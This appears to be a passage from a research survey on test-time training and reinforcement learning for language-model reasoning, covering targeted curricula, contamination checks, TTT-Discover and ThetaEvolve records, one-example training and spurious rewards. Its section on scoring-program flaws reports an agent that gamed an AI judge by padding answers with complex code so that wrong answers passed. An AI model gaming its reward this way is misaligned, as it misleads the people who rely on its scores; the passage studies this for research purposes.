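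Other work on selecting problems for RLVR, without a specific target, also finds modest gains over random selection. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gained 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks by selecting problems that barely engaged the parts of the model most involved in reasoning. They had expected the opposite to work best, and conclude that a problem's value depends on the model and the training set-up. *IRDS* (2026) proposes selecting problems related to the model's observed failures. SIFT selects problems without information about failures, so part of a curriculum may cover skills the model already has.

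### More attempts before and after training

If targeted training only made existing successes more frequent, the starting model should catch up when both models get many attempts. For Qwen3-8B, whether it does depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | pass@1, before → after | pass@8, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7% → 50.8% | 46.5% → 67.4% | 63.2% → 79.0% |
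| AIME 2025 | 23.3% → 41.7% | 40.1% → 62.1% | 56.7% → 78.5% |
| CodeElo | 13.7% → 29.3% | 28.3% → 43.0% | 39.7% → 51.4% |
| Codeforces | 20.9% → 33.4% | 33.6% → 38.3% | 42.6% → 43.7% |
| MATH500 | 69.6% → 85.1% | 85.7% → 89.4% | 90.1% → 91.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1% → 58.4% | 80.6% → 80.7% | 92.4% → 91.4% |

On Codeforces and MATH500, the gap between the starting and trained models nearly closes, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. On GPQA-Diamond the starting model ends slightly ahead, but that means little, because random guessing among four options would reach 90% with eight attempts. The gap remains larger on the two AIME sets and CodeElo. On AIME 2025, the trained model does about as well with four attempts as the starting model does with 64, and it still leads by 22 points when both get 64. The starting model might catch up if given thousands of attempts, but the researchers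 did not test this.

These figures compare the trained model with the starting model, so they include the effect of reinforcement learning in general. The researchers credit both the changed cap and the choice of problems. As evidence that the choice of problems matters, they report that a single attempt after targeted training is right more often than the majority answer among 64 attempts after general training.

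### Better reasoning or a readable answer

A model can lose points because its reasoning is wrong, because it runs out of space, or because it fails to put the answer where the checking program looks for it. Reinforcement learning fixes the last fault quickly. To separate it from better reasoning, the researchers estimate how well the starting model would have scored if all its answers had been readable. They assume that unreadable answers, including those cut off by the length limit, are right no more often than readable ones. The improvement in reasoning is then at least

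score after training − (score before training ÷ share of readable answers before training)

This cuts the gain for Qwen3-8B from 15.6 points to 6.0 on MATH500 and from 29.2 to 21.0 on the 2024 AIME, and the lower bound stays positive on all seven benchmarks. For a stronger starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the lower bounds on the two AIME sets are −26.3 and −18.6. When the lower bound is negative, this method can't rule out formatting and length as the whole explanation for the gain, but it doesn't show that reasoning got worse.

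Qwen's developers report in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode scores 87.4% on MATH500 with no further training when answers may run to 32,768 tokens. That is above the 85.1% it reached after targeted training with the shorter limit, so the MATH500 gain can't count as better reasoning. On the AIME, the trained model still scores much higher than the starting model. Even with 38,912 tokens, the starting model scores 29.1% on the 2024 set and 20.9% on the 2025 set, compared with 50.8% and 41.7% after training.

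In the same report, Qwen3-8B scores 76.0% and 67.3% on these two sets in thinking mode. The model therefore already had the ability to solve many of these problems, and switching to thinking mode with a longer limit brought out more of this ability than the curriculum did. Elicitation is thus a likely explanation for much of the AIME gain, even though 64 attempts in non-thinking mode did not reveal this ability. Formatting is a weaker explanation for why targeted training does better than general training, since general training also teaches the model to give readable answers.

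### Gains that stay within one benchmark

Problems in a benchmark often share features besides their subject. They may come from the same few writers, rely on certain tricks or require answers in an unusual form. A curriculum selected for similarity to those problems gives the model practice with these features, but that practice is of little use on a benchmark that lacks them.

The researchers tested each trained model on all the benchmarks. Models did best on the benchmark they had trained for and severely underperformed on unrelated ones. Gains carried over between similar mathematics benchmarks, and more from programming to mathematics than the reverse. The published comparison rescales the scores on each benchmark, so it shows which model did better but not whether the unrelated scores stayed flat or fell below the starting model's. Either way, a score from such training can be compared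 with another model's only if both had the same preparation.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports absolute figures for a related effect. The researchers trained a model to imitate worked solutions to rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% both on that half and on the other half, which had no rewritten versions in the training set. Accuracy on a separate set of detective stories stayed at about 28%, though the model was close to guessing there, so a small benefit might not have shown. In programming, however, training on rewritten versions of one benchmark's problems also raised the score on a second benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

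### Overlap between the pool and the test problems

A system that searches a pool for the closest match to a test problem will find a copy if there is one. The researchers removed pool problems that shared a run of 32 tokens with a benchmark problem or had at least 75% similar text. For mathematics, they removed a match only if the answers also matched. They did not filter the collection of questions from many subjects, which probably supplied much of the GPQA-Diamond curriculum. They also found and removed hidden Codeforces and CodeElo test cases that a widely used testing package had leaked into the prompts.

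Such filters miss problems that are the same in substance but worded differently. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, acknowledges this about its own filter. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several published filters on pairs of such problems, and the best removed 6.5% of them. They also searched the training data of Olmo 3, another open model, and found at least one match for 76% of the Codeforces test problems. Matches were much more common among the pairs that an embedding model rated most similar, and SIFT searches in much the same way.

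However, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on similar problems, with true matches excluded, did not raise scores. Hidden matches could therefore explain the gains from test-time curricula, but the models in that study learned by imitation, which *Learning on the Job* found unsuitable for short targeted training. In the latter paper, accuracy first fell to nearly zero even when a model learned by imitation from the test problems themselves.

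Two further checks address overlap between the training pool and the tests. The LiveCodeBench test uses problems released since February 2025, while the pool's problems from that source end in August 2024. Targeted training still raised the score by 6.7 points, but only 1.3 of those points came from targeting, the smallest gain from targeting among the seven benchmarks. In the second check, reinforcement learning directly on the test problems improved scores slightly faster than the curriculum did and reached a higher score, so the curriculum was not equivalent to having the test set. Neither check rules out reworded test problems in the pool for the older programming benchmarks, where the gains from targeting were second only to those on AIME 2024.

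### When the pool runs out

A fixed pool of problems limits what targeted training can teach a strong model. An alternative, Maj-TTRL, trains on the target questions themselves and treats the model's most common answer as correct. The curriculum beat Maj-TTRL on both AIME sets for Qwen3-8B. For the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, however, Maj-TTRL reached 55.8% on AIME 2025, against 45.8% with the curriculum and 47.5% with general training. Later methods build on Maj-TTRL's approach. *SelectTTRL* (2026) uses a model's internal state to choose which test questions to train on, and *TTCS* (2026) generates variants of them, as AlphaProof did.

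The researchers also built a separate curriculum for each of the 30 questions in AIME 2025. This led to a higher score than a single curriculum for the whole set, but each question received as much training as all 30 had shared before. Separate curricula for the biology, physics and chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond did about as well as a joint one, so narrower targeting does not always help.

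## TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve: training on a single open problem

A test-time curriculum needs a pool of related problems with known answers, and an open research problem may not have one. ThetaEvolve (November 2025) and TTT-Discover (January 2026) therefore trained models on the open problem alone. Both set records on problems that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had already worked on. AlphaEvolve prompts Gemini models to improve the better programs in a database it maintains. It never changes the models' weights, so it is a useful baseline for systems that do.

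### Why a numerical score helps

Both systems need problems whose solutions can be scored numerically. One example is the minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955. If we split the integers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, we can count, for each integer k, the pairs in which a number from A exceeds a number from B by exactly k. The problem asks how small the best split can make the largest of these counts, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had shown that the answer lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

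Anyone can try to lower the upper bound by writing a step function. This is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, averaging 1/2, that gives the share of A in each stretch of the range. A short program then computes the bound the list proves. A constant share of 1/2 proves a bound of 0.5, and the four steps 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1/4 prove 0.40625. The best human construction had 51 steps.

The first two lists are mathematically worthless, but the second scores better, so a model can learn from the difference long before it gets near the record. A yes-or-no reward, like the one for a proof, would give both the same failing score.

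A score also identifies good partial solutions, which later attempts can start from. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough argument for why this matters. If a record solution takes several successive improvements, the chance of making them all in one attempt is roughly the product of their separate chances. For five improvements with a one in 100 chance each, that is one in ten billion. A system that saves every improvement and continues from it needs about 100 attempts per improvement, or 500 in total.

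### How TTT-Discover works

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete training environment from one problem. The prompt contains a description of the problem and an earlier solution. The model, usually OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, reasons about the problem and writes a program. For a mathematics problem, the system runs the program, which usually contains an optimisation routine, and scores the construction it produces. For a programming task, the system scores the program itself. When the aim is a low upper bound, the reward is inversely proportional to the bound. Invalid solutions get a reward of zero.

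A run repeats four steps:

1. The system picks eight earlier solutions from an archive. At the start, the archive usually contains only random or very basic solutions.
2. The model makes 64 attempts from each of the eight, for a total of 512.
3. The system scores the attempts and adds the best two from each starting solution to the archive, which holds about 1,000.
4. It updates the model once, adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones alone.

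TTT-Discover runs for 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, and returns the best solution found at any point. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that each run costs about $500.

The rule for picking starting solutions resembles the one in AlphaProof's tree search. Each solution in the archive gets the score

best reward reached from it + c × reward range × rank weight × √(1 + T) ÷ (1 + n)

where T is the number of times the system has used any solution as a starting point, n is the number of times it has used this solution or its descendants, and c is a constant. The rank weight is larger for solutions with higher rewards. AlphaProof's rule uses the average value found so far, whereas this one uses the best. A solution that usually leads nowhere but once led to a large improvement therefore keeps a high score. Within a round, the system also avoids picking a solution together with its own ancestors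 or descendants, so that the eight starting points differ.

### An objective that favours the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, because developers expect to use the trained model many times. Yuksekgonul and colleagues want one excellent solution to one problem. They write that the model is "merely a means towards this end", and that it may do badly on average as long as it beats the record once. Their objective is

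J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts from the same starting solution, and β is a positive number. The larger β is, the more the highest rewards dominate. Suppose one model always scores 1, while another scores 2 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.2. With β = 5, however, J is 5 for the first model and about 7.7 for the second. With β = 1, the first is ahead again, by 1 to 0.49.

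During training, each attempt gets the advantage

e^(βR) ÷ (average of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

along with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The system chooses β separately for each group, so that the weight concentrates on the best attempts to a fixed degree. The measure of concentration is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, and the target is ln 2, the value that would result from sharing all the weight equally among half the attempts. For four attempts with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives a β of about 1.45 and the following advantages:

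| Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | −0.96 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.83 |
| 3 | +0.45 | −0.28 |
| 4 | +1.34 | +2.07 |

GRPO makes the second-best attempt more probable, while TTT-Discover reinforces only the best one. Its implementation compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, which further increases the best attempt's advantage.

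Recalculating β matters most near the record, where rewards barely differ. If the four rewards were 1.001, 1.002, 1.003 and 1.004, a fixed β of 2 would give advantages of at most 0.003. The adaptive rule makes β 1,000 times larger and gives the same advantages as in the table.

### Results on nine problems

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they attempted, so readers can calculate their success rate. In mathematics, they worked on the Erdős problem, circle packing and two autocorrelation inequalities. In circle packing, the goal is to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. Both inequalities concern the convolution of a non-negative function with itself. For the first, the score is the convolution's peak divided by the square of the original function's area, and lower is better. A constant function scores 2. For the second, flatter convolutions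 score higher.

The other tasks are two kernels (programs that carry out one operation on a graphics chip), two past programming contests from the site AtCoder, and removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

| Problem (which direction is better) | Best human | Best other AI | 25,600 attempts without training | TTT-Discover | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | Record |
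| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50313 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | Record |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9414 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | Missed |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.634 | 2.635983 | – | 2.635983 | Tied |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 | Record |
| MLA-Decode kernel on an MI300X chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 | Missed |
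| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 | Record |
| AtCoder contest 58, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 | Record |
| Single-cell denoising (higher) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 | Record |

The paper's abstract claims a new state of the art in "almost all" of the problems. By this count, it set a new record on six of the nine, tied one and fell short on two. The circle packing runs used the smaller Qwen3-8B, which also tied the record for 32 circles. The 0.70 for denoising comes from the researchers' own comparison run of OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve.

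The margins vary widely. On the A100, an older chip, the TriMul kernel took 2,198 microseconds against 4,531 for the best human entry, even though it was timed only on the H100 during training. In AtCoder contest 39, the margin was 65 points out of 567,000, and the run started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth. The Erdős upper bound fell by 0.000048, which is 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement but about 2.5% of the remaining distance to the lower bound.

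Outside experts reviewed several of the solutions. The organisers of the kernel competition wrote that the TriMul kernel's strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed on better". They also warned that its use of lower-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads.

### Training against sampling

For most of the problems, the researchers also ran the starting model for 25,600 independent attempts without training. On the Erdős problem, the best of these attempts beat AlphaEvolve's bound by 0.000018, compared with 0.000048 for the trained model. Beating that bound is therefore not in itself evidence that training helped.

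On most of the other problems, sampling alone fell well short. But those runs began every attempt from the same initial solution, so they lacked the archive as well as the training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two only for the TriMul kernel. The best running times in microseconds, with the same number of attempts in every case, were:

| | No reuse of earlier solutions | Reuse of earlier solutions |
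|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training on the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training on the best-attempt objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training without the archive achieved almost nothing. Using the archive alone cut the time by more than half, but the kernel was still slower than the best human one. Adding ordinary training to the archive helped little, and only the best-attempt objective produced a large further gain. With β fixed at 2, the time was 1,484 microseconds, so beating the human record also required choosing β adaptively.

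The weak result for average-reward training fits *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), in which ordinary GRPO on kernel tasks worked best after one or two steps, and further training made the results worse. But that experiment had only 320 attempts.

The TriMul comparison covers only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. The versions also get the same number of attempts but not the same amount of compute, because updating the weights takes compute that sampling doesn't need.

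### ThetaEvolve's two records

In ThetaEvolve, the model edits existing programs. Each step takes 32 programs from a database of up to 10,000 and generates 16 edited versions of each, for a total of 512. Training uses GRPO, so it optimizes the average reward. A model trained on a single task may learn to return the best program it has seen, so the system gives a negative reward to any program that is identical, apart from comments, to one already in the database.

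The main results came from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. It packed 26 circles with a total radius of 2.63598308, compared with AlphaEvolve's original 2.63586276. It also lowered AlphaEvolve's bound for the first autocorrelation inequality from 1.503164 to 1.503133.

These records show what a small model can do with a good search procedure, but neither shows that training was needed. On circle packing, runs with and without training both beat AlphaEvolve's figure. On the autocorrelation inequality, Wang and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Their record came from a search that started from AlphaEvolve's best function and made small changes to it. When the search started from a simple program, it reached 1.5068, which beats the best human bound but not AlphaEvolve's.

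Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B reached 1.50525 on this inequality, against ThetaEvolve's 1.50681, and they credit their objective and their rule for reusing solutions. But ThetaEvolve's result involved no training, so the comparison can't show that one training objective is better than the other. On the second inequality, where both systems did train, TTT-Discover scored 0.9472 and ThetaEvolve scored 0.9468.

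### ThetaEvolve with and without training

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that training helps in separate experiments with three random seeds per setting. The table gives average scores for the eight-billion-parameter model. The third autocorrelation inequality allows negative values, and the determinant task is to find a 29 × 29 matrix of 1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant.

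| Task (which direction is better) | Search with training, 65 steps | Search alone, 65 steps | Search alone, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.635984 | 2.635420 | 2.635954 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Largest determinant (higher) | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |

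ThetaEvolve repeated three of these tasks with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. At equal numbers of steps, search with training had a better average score than search without it in all seven combinations of model and task, and did better in 18 of the 21 comparisons between runs with the same seed. Longer search without training sometimes made up the difference. On the determinant task, the smaller model averaged 0.481 after 100 steps with training and 0.492 after 300 steps without it. All of these determinants are far below the best known value, which would score 0.936.

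Two control experiments help explain the gains. Rewarding the model only for producing a properly formatted edit gave slightly worse results than no training, so learning the format was not enough to produce them. Training that always started from the initial program also did worse than search alone, which is consistent with the TriMul result that training depends on the archive.

### Whether the trained weights are useful elsewhere

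A record from either system depends on both the trained weights and the archive. By the last round, the model is improving solutions that took thousands of attempts to find, and the untrained model might do nearly as well from the same starting points. To test the weights alone, Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on circle packing for 150 steps, then used it in a new search with no further training. Its solutions improved faster than the original model's and reached a better final score, so training had changed the weights in a way that helped with the task. The score was slightly below that of the full training run.

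The same model also did better than the original on tasks it had not trained on. Its average scores there often matched or exceeded those of models trained on those tasks. This is transfer, but only between similar tasks, because every task involved editing a program that optimises a numerical construction. The improvement may reflect skill at revising such programs more than mathematical insight. These results also come from a single trained checkpoint of a small model.

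Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test for transfer, and their stated aim did not require it. Their objective may even hinder transfer, since it allows poor average performance. So the TTT-Discover records don't show how well gpt-oss-120b would do on a new problem without the same kind of training. The procedure is fairly general, though, since it set these records with nearly all the same settings from mathematics to biology.

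Other researchers do aim for a reusable skill. *HarnessTTT* (2026) describes the Finch models, which were trained on records of many earlier searches to make them better at new ones.

### Written memory as an alternative to training

A frozen model can also benefit from its earlier attempts if it uses written notes about them. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept TTT-Discover's archive and replaced the weight updates with two sets of notes. One set contains practical lessons, such as which coding mistakes to avoid, and the other describes ideas that raised the score of an earlier solution. The same model writes the notes, selects the relevant ones and applies them.

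They also ran TTT-Discover's search on the mathematics problems with neither training nor notes, a comparison missing from the original paper:

| Problem and model (which direction is better) | Search alone | With training | With written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős, gpt-oss-120b (lower) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First inequality, gpt-oss-120b (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
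| Second inequality, gpt-oss-120b (higher) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |
| Erdős, Qwen3-8B (lower) | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| First inequality, Qwen3-8B (lower) | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
| Second inequality, Qwen3-8B (higher) | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |

Training did better than search alone in five of the six cases and made practically no difference in the sixth. Written notes did best in all six, and with Qwen3-8B they needed 83% to 85% less compute than training. Combining notes with training did worse than notes alone on both problems where Liu and colleagues tried it.

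These differences may be partly luck. The training scores come from the original paper rather than new runs, and single runs can vary a good deal. On the Erdős problem, where lower is better, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380906 with independent attempts and 0.380945 with the archive, the reverse of what happened with the kernel. In ThetaEvolve's framework, a new run without training scored 0.9474 on the second inequality, higher than the 0.9469 from the best of the three original runs with training.

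Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, found clearer benefits from training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to describe possible changes in words, while a much stronger frozen model, GLM-5.2, wrote the code. With the same number of attempts, training the small model raised the score on a shape-packing task from 84.85 to 91.89 and cut the TriMul time from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds. Showing the small model a summary of a second earlier solution had a larger effect on TriMul than training did, cutting the time to 1,167 microseconds, but it lowered the packing score to 82.12.

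By then, other systems had beaten some of TTT-Discover's records. With a larger guide model, Jiang and colleagues reached 1,129 microseconds on TriMul and 850.08 million points in AtCoder contest 58. They also measured TTT-Discover's published kernel at 1,262 microseconds in their own software environment, compared with the original 1,161. The change of environment raised the time by about 9%, so kernel times are comparable only when measured in the same set-up.

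### Flaws in the scoring program

A model trained against a scoring program learns whatever raises the score, including ways to exploit errors in the program. *Gaia2* (2026) reports an example in which an agent was trained with another language model as part of the scorer. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the judging model to accept wrong answers. Wang and colleagues keep the scoring code in a file that the model's programs can't change, but this doesn't stop the model from exploiting errors in the scoring code itself.

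AlphaEvolve's scorer for the third autocorrelation inequality had such an error. The correct score depends on the largest absolute value of the self-convolution, but AlphaEvolve's code found the largest value and then took its absolute value. If the values were 3 and −10, the code would use 3 instead of 10, so it could miss a large negative peak. Wang and colleagues corrected the formula and found that AlphaEvolve's function, which had supposedly proved a bound of 1.4557, scored substantially worse. Because of the correction, their own 1.4930 can't be compared directly with the earlier figure.

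Even small tolerances matter when records differ in the sixth decimal place. OpenEvolve's circle-packing scorer allows overlaps of up to one millionth, so Wang and colleagues had to shrink their circles slightly before claiming a record under the strict rules.

In the denoising task, the scorer worked as intended but measured only part of what biologists care about. TTT-Discover's solution included steps that directly optimise the benchmark's metric. Eric Sun, the biologist who reviewed it, wrote that better scores on such metrics may not always lead to new biological insights.

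### What a small numerical improvement shows

A bound lower in the fifth decimal place is a valid mathematical result and can be hard to obtain. Its value as evidence about a model's reasoning depends on where the improvement came from. For the first autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover's programs mostly used linear programming, following a method mathematicians published in 2010. The important later step was to focus on the constraints closest to binding. The final function had 30,000 steps, compared with 1,319 in AlphaEvolve's, so some of the gain may come from finer resolution.

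Prompts can also supply some of the ideas. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 to summarise earlier work and suggest directions for three of their tasks. *CURIO* (2026), a later system of the same kind, includes the scoring code and a description of the published linear-programming approach in its prompt for the first autocorrelation inequality. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured the effect of such hints on ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve found its best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

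They also tested how much the search method matters, using frozen models on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

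On one of the nine, the uncertainty inequality, every method had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to search a larger class of functions and make the optimisation easier. With the same budget, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from search. None of the search systems could have made that change, because they all worked within a fixed formulation of the problem.

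## Training on one example, and what the starting model could already do

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover trained a model on a single open problem to solve that problem. Researchers can also train a model on a single ordinary exercise and then test it on other problems. One exercise teaches almost no mathematics, so if the test scores rise sharply, the starting model probably already had most of the ability.

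### One exercise and two million attempts

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, April 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on one problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

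Wang and colleagues trained the model using GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. Each step normally uses 128 different problems, so they filled the batch with 128 copies of one problem. The model attempted each copy eight times, making 1,024 attempts per step and about two million over 2,000 steps. The method therefore saves data but not computing, and they say it may need more computing than ordinary training.

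To choose the problem, they trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and recorded its success rate on each one in every pass. They then ranked the problems by how much this rate varied. The main result comes from training on the thirteenth problem in this ranking, but the ranking didn't matter much. They tried 14 problems individually, from the top, middle and bottom of the list, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer in the key and one was too hard for the model.

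The top-ranked problem is easy. The pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and the task is to find the wind speed. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key gives 12.8. Before any training, 57.8% of the model's attempts ended in 12.7 and another 6.3% in 12.8, so the model could already solve the problem.

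Within 100 steps the model was solving the training problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept rising. With the thirteenth problem, the six-benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. When all eight attempts in a group succeed, GRPO provides no learning signal. But the training also included an entropy term that rewards varied output, which caused occasional mistakes. A single failure among eight attempts gets an advantage of −2.65, so even rare mistakes kept the training going. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model's solutions to it had turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its solutions to the test problems were still readable.

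### How much of the gain was formatting

The scoring program looks for the final answer inside a box, a standard typesetting command. At the start, only 60% of the model's responses to MATH500 contained one. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the training again with a reward for any answer the program could read, right or wrong. They also tried several other controls:

| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 | Average of six |
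|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.0% | 8.1% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem and a solution shown in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 19.9% | 5.4% | 25.5% |
| Entropy term alone for 20 steps, no reward | 63.4% | 14.3% | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| Reward for a readable answer to the sail problem | 65.4% | 22.1% | 3.8% | 29.2% |
| Reward for the correct cube root of 2,048 | 65.4% | 23.2% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
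| Reward for the correct answer to the sail problem | 72.8% | 29.8% | 7.1% | 35.0% |
| Reward for correct answers to 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 32.4% | 8.3% | 35.9% |

Rewarding readable answers accounted for 29.4 of the 36.8 points that training on the sail problem added on MATH500, and for two thirds of the gain in the average score. Most of the gain from ordinary training also came from this reward. Used alone with all 1,209 problems, it raised the MATH500 score to 65.0%.

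Calling this effect "formatting" is slightly misleading. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model look for a correct answer anywhere in each of the starting model's responses, boxed or not. It accepted 35.8% of them, almost the same share as the scoring program did, so few correct answers were outside the boxes. A bigger problem was that about 40% of the responses ended in endless repetition, and the training largely taught the model to finish its solutions.

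The size of the gain also depends on how the starting model is prompted. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tested the same starting model on the same 500 problems and measured 62.6% instead of 36.0%. From that baseline, a final score of 73.6% is a gain of 11 points rather than 37.6. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced a similar gap to the chat template, the standard wrapping that marks where a user's message begins and ends. The template sharply lowered the starting scores of Qwen models that had not been trained on conversations. For the seven-billion-parameter version, most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score the model had without the template.

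Some of the improvement is still unexplained. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem added 7.4 points on MATH500, and 5.8 on average, beyond what the reward for readable answers added. Training on the cube root alone added almost nothing, so the other steps of the sail problem seem to matter. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release, the total gain was 2.5 points, or six more correct answers in 240 attempts.

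Models with fewer faults of this kind had less to gain. Training on the sail problem raised the average score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the six benchmarks from 17.5% to 19.0%. The average for a version of the Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions rose from 35.6% to 37.1%.

### One problem that improved several subjects

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, for 140 steps on single problems and tested it on questions from many subjects. Most of the problems came from MATH, a collection of competition exercises. They also had strong models write new problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology, then selected the one that required the widest range of mathematical skills.

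| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average of eight subject groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| One prealgebra problem shown in the prompt, no training | 22.3% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 19.4% |
| Training on the full MATH set | 37.2% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| Training on 1,389 selected problems | 38.0% | 11.6% | 11.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
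| Training on one prealgebra problem | 38.0% | 17.4% | 12.2% | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| Training on the selected new problem | 38.3% | 20.6% | 15.7% | 54.2% | 30.8% |

The model can't have learned biology from a prealgebra exercise. Much of the biology test is multiple choice with at most ten options, so a starting score of 5.1% is worse than guessing, and the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Putting a worked mathematics problem in the prompt raised the score to 40.3%, so most of the gain in biology comes from eliciting what the model could already do. In mathematics, the same prompt added only 1.9 points and training added about 18, so prompting can't account for the gain there. Larger training sets gave weaker results outside mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

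The selected new problem, which was the most effective training problem in the experiment, is to calculate how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The answer key gives two, but by the problem's own figures, the bonds need 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply about 598.5, so the correct answer is three. Training on this problem therefore seems to have rewarded a wrong answer.

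Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers. On the sail problem, training with the exact value, 12.7, worked about as well as training with the answer key's 12.8. When they changed the key to 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, the MATH500 score still rose to 57.0%. When they changed the key to a number the model would never produce, so that the model never received a reward, the score reached 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy term alone.

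### Random rewards

Rulin Shao and colleagues went further in *Spurious Rewards* and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, this raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but someone who ran only the normal training would credit all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers. The gain from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with them.

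Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the cap that GRPO puts on each update. Suppose the cap is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't become 20% more likely, because its probability would exceed 1, so the cap limits only large decreases. Random updates can therefore make the model's most common habits slightly more common. One of this model's habits is to reason by writing computer code, and its answers in mathematics tend to be better when it does.

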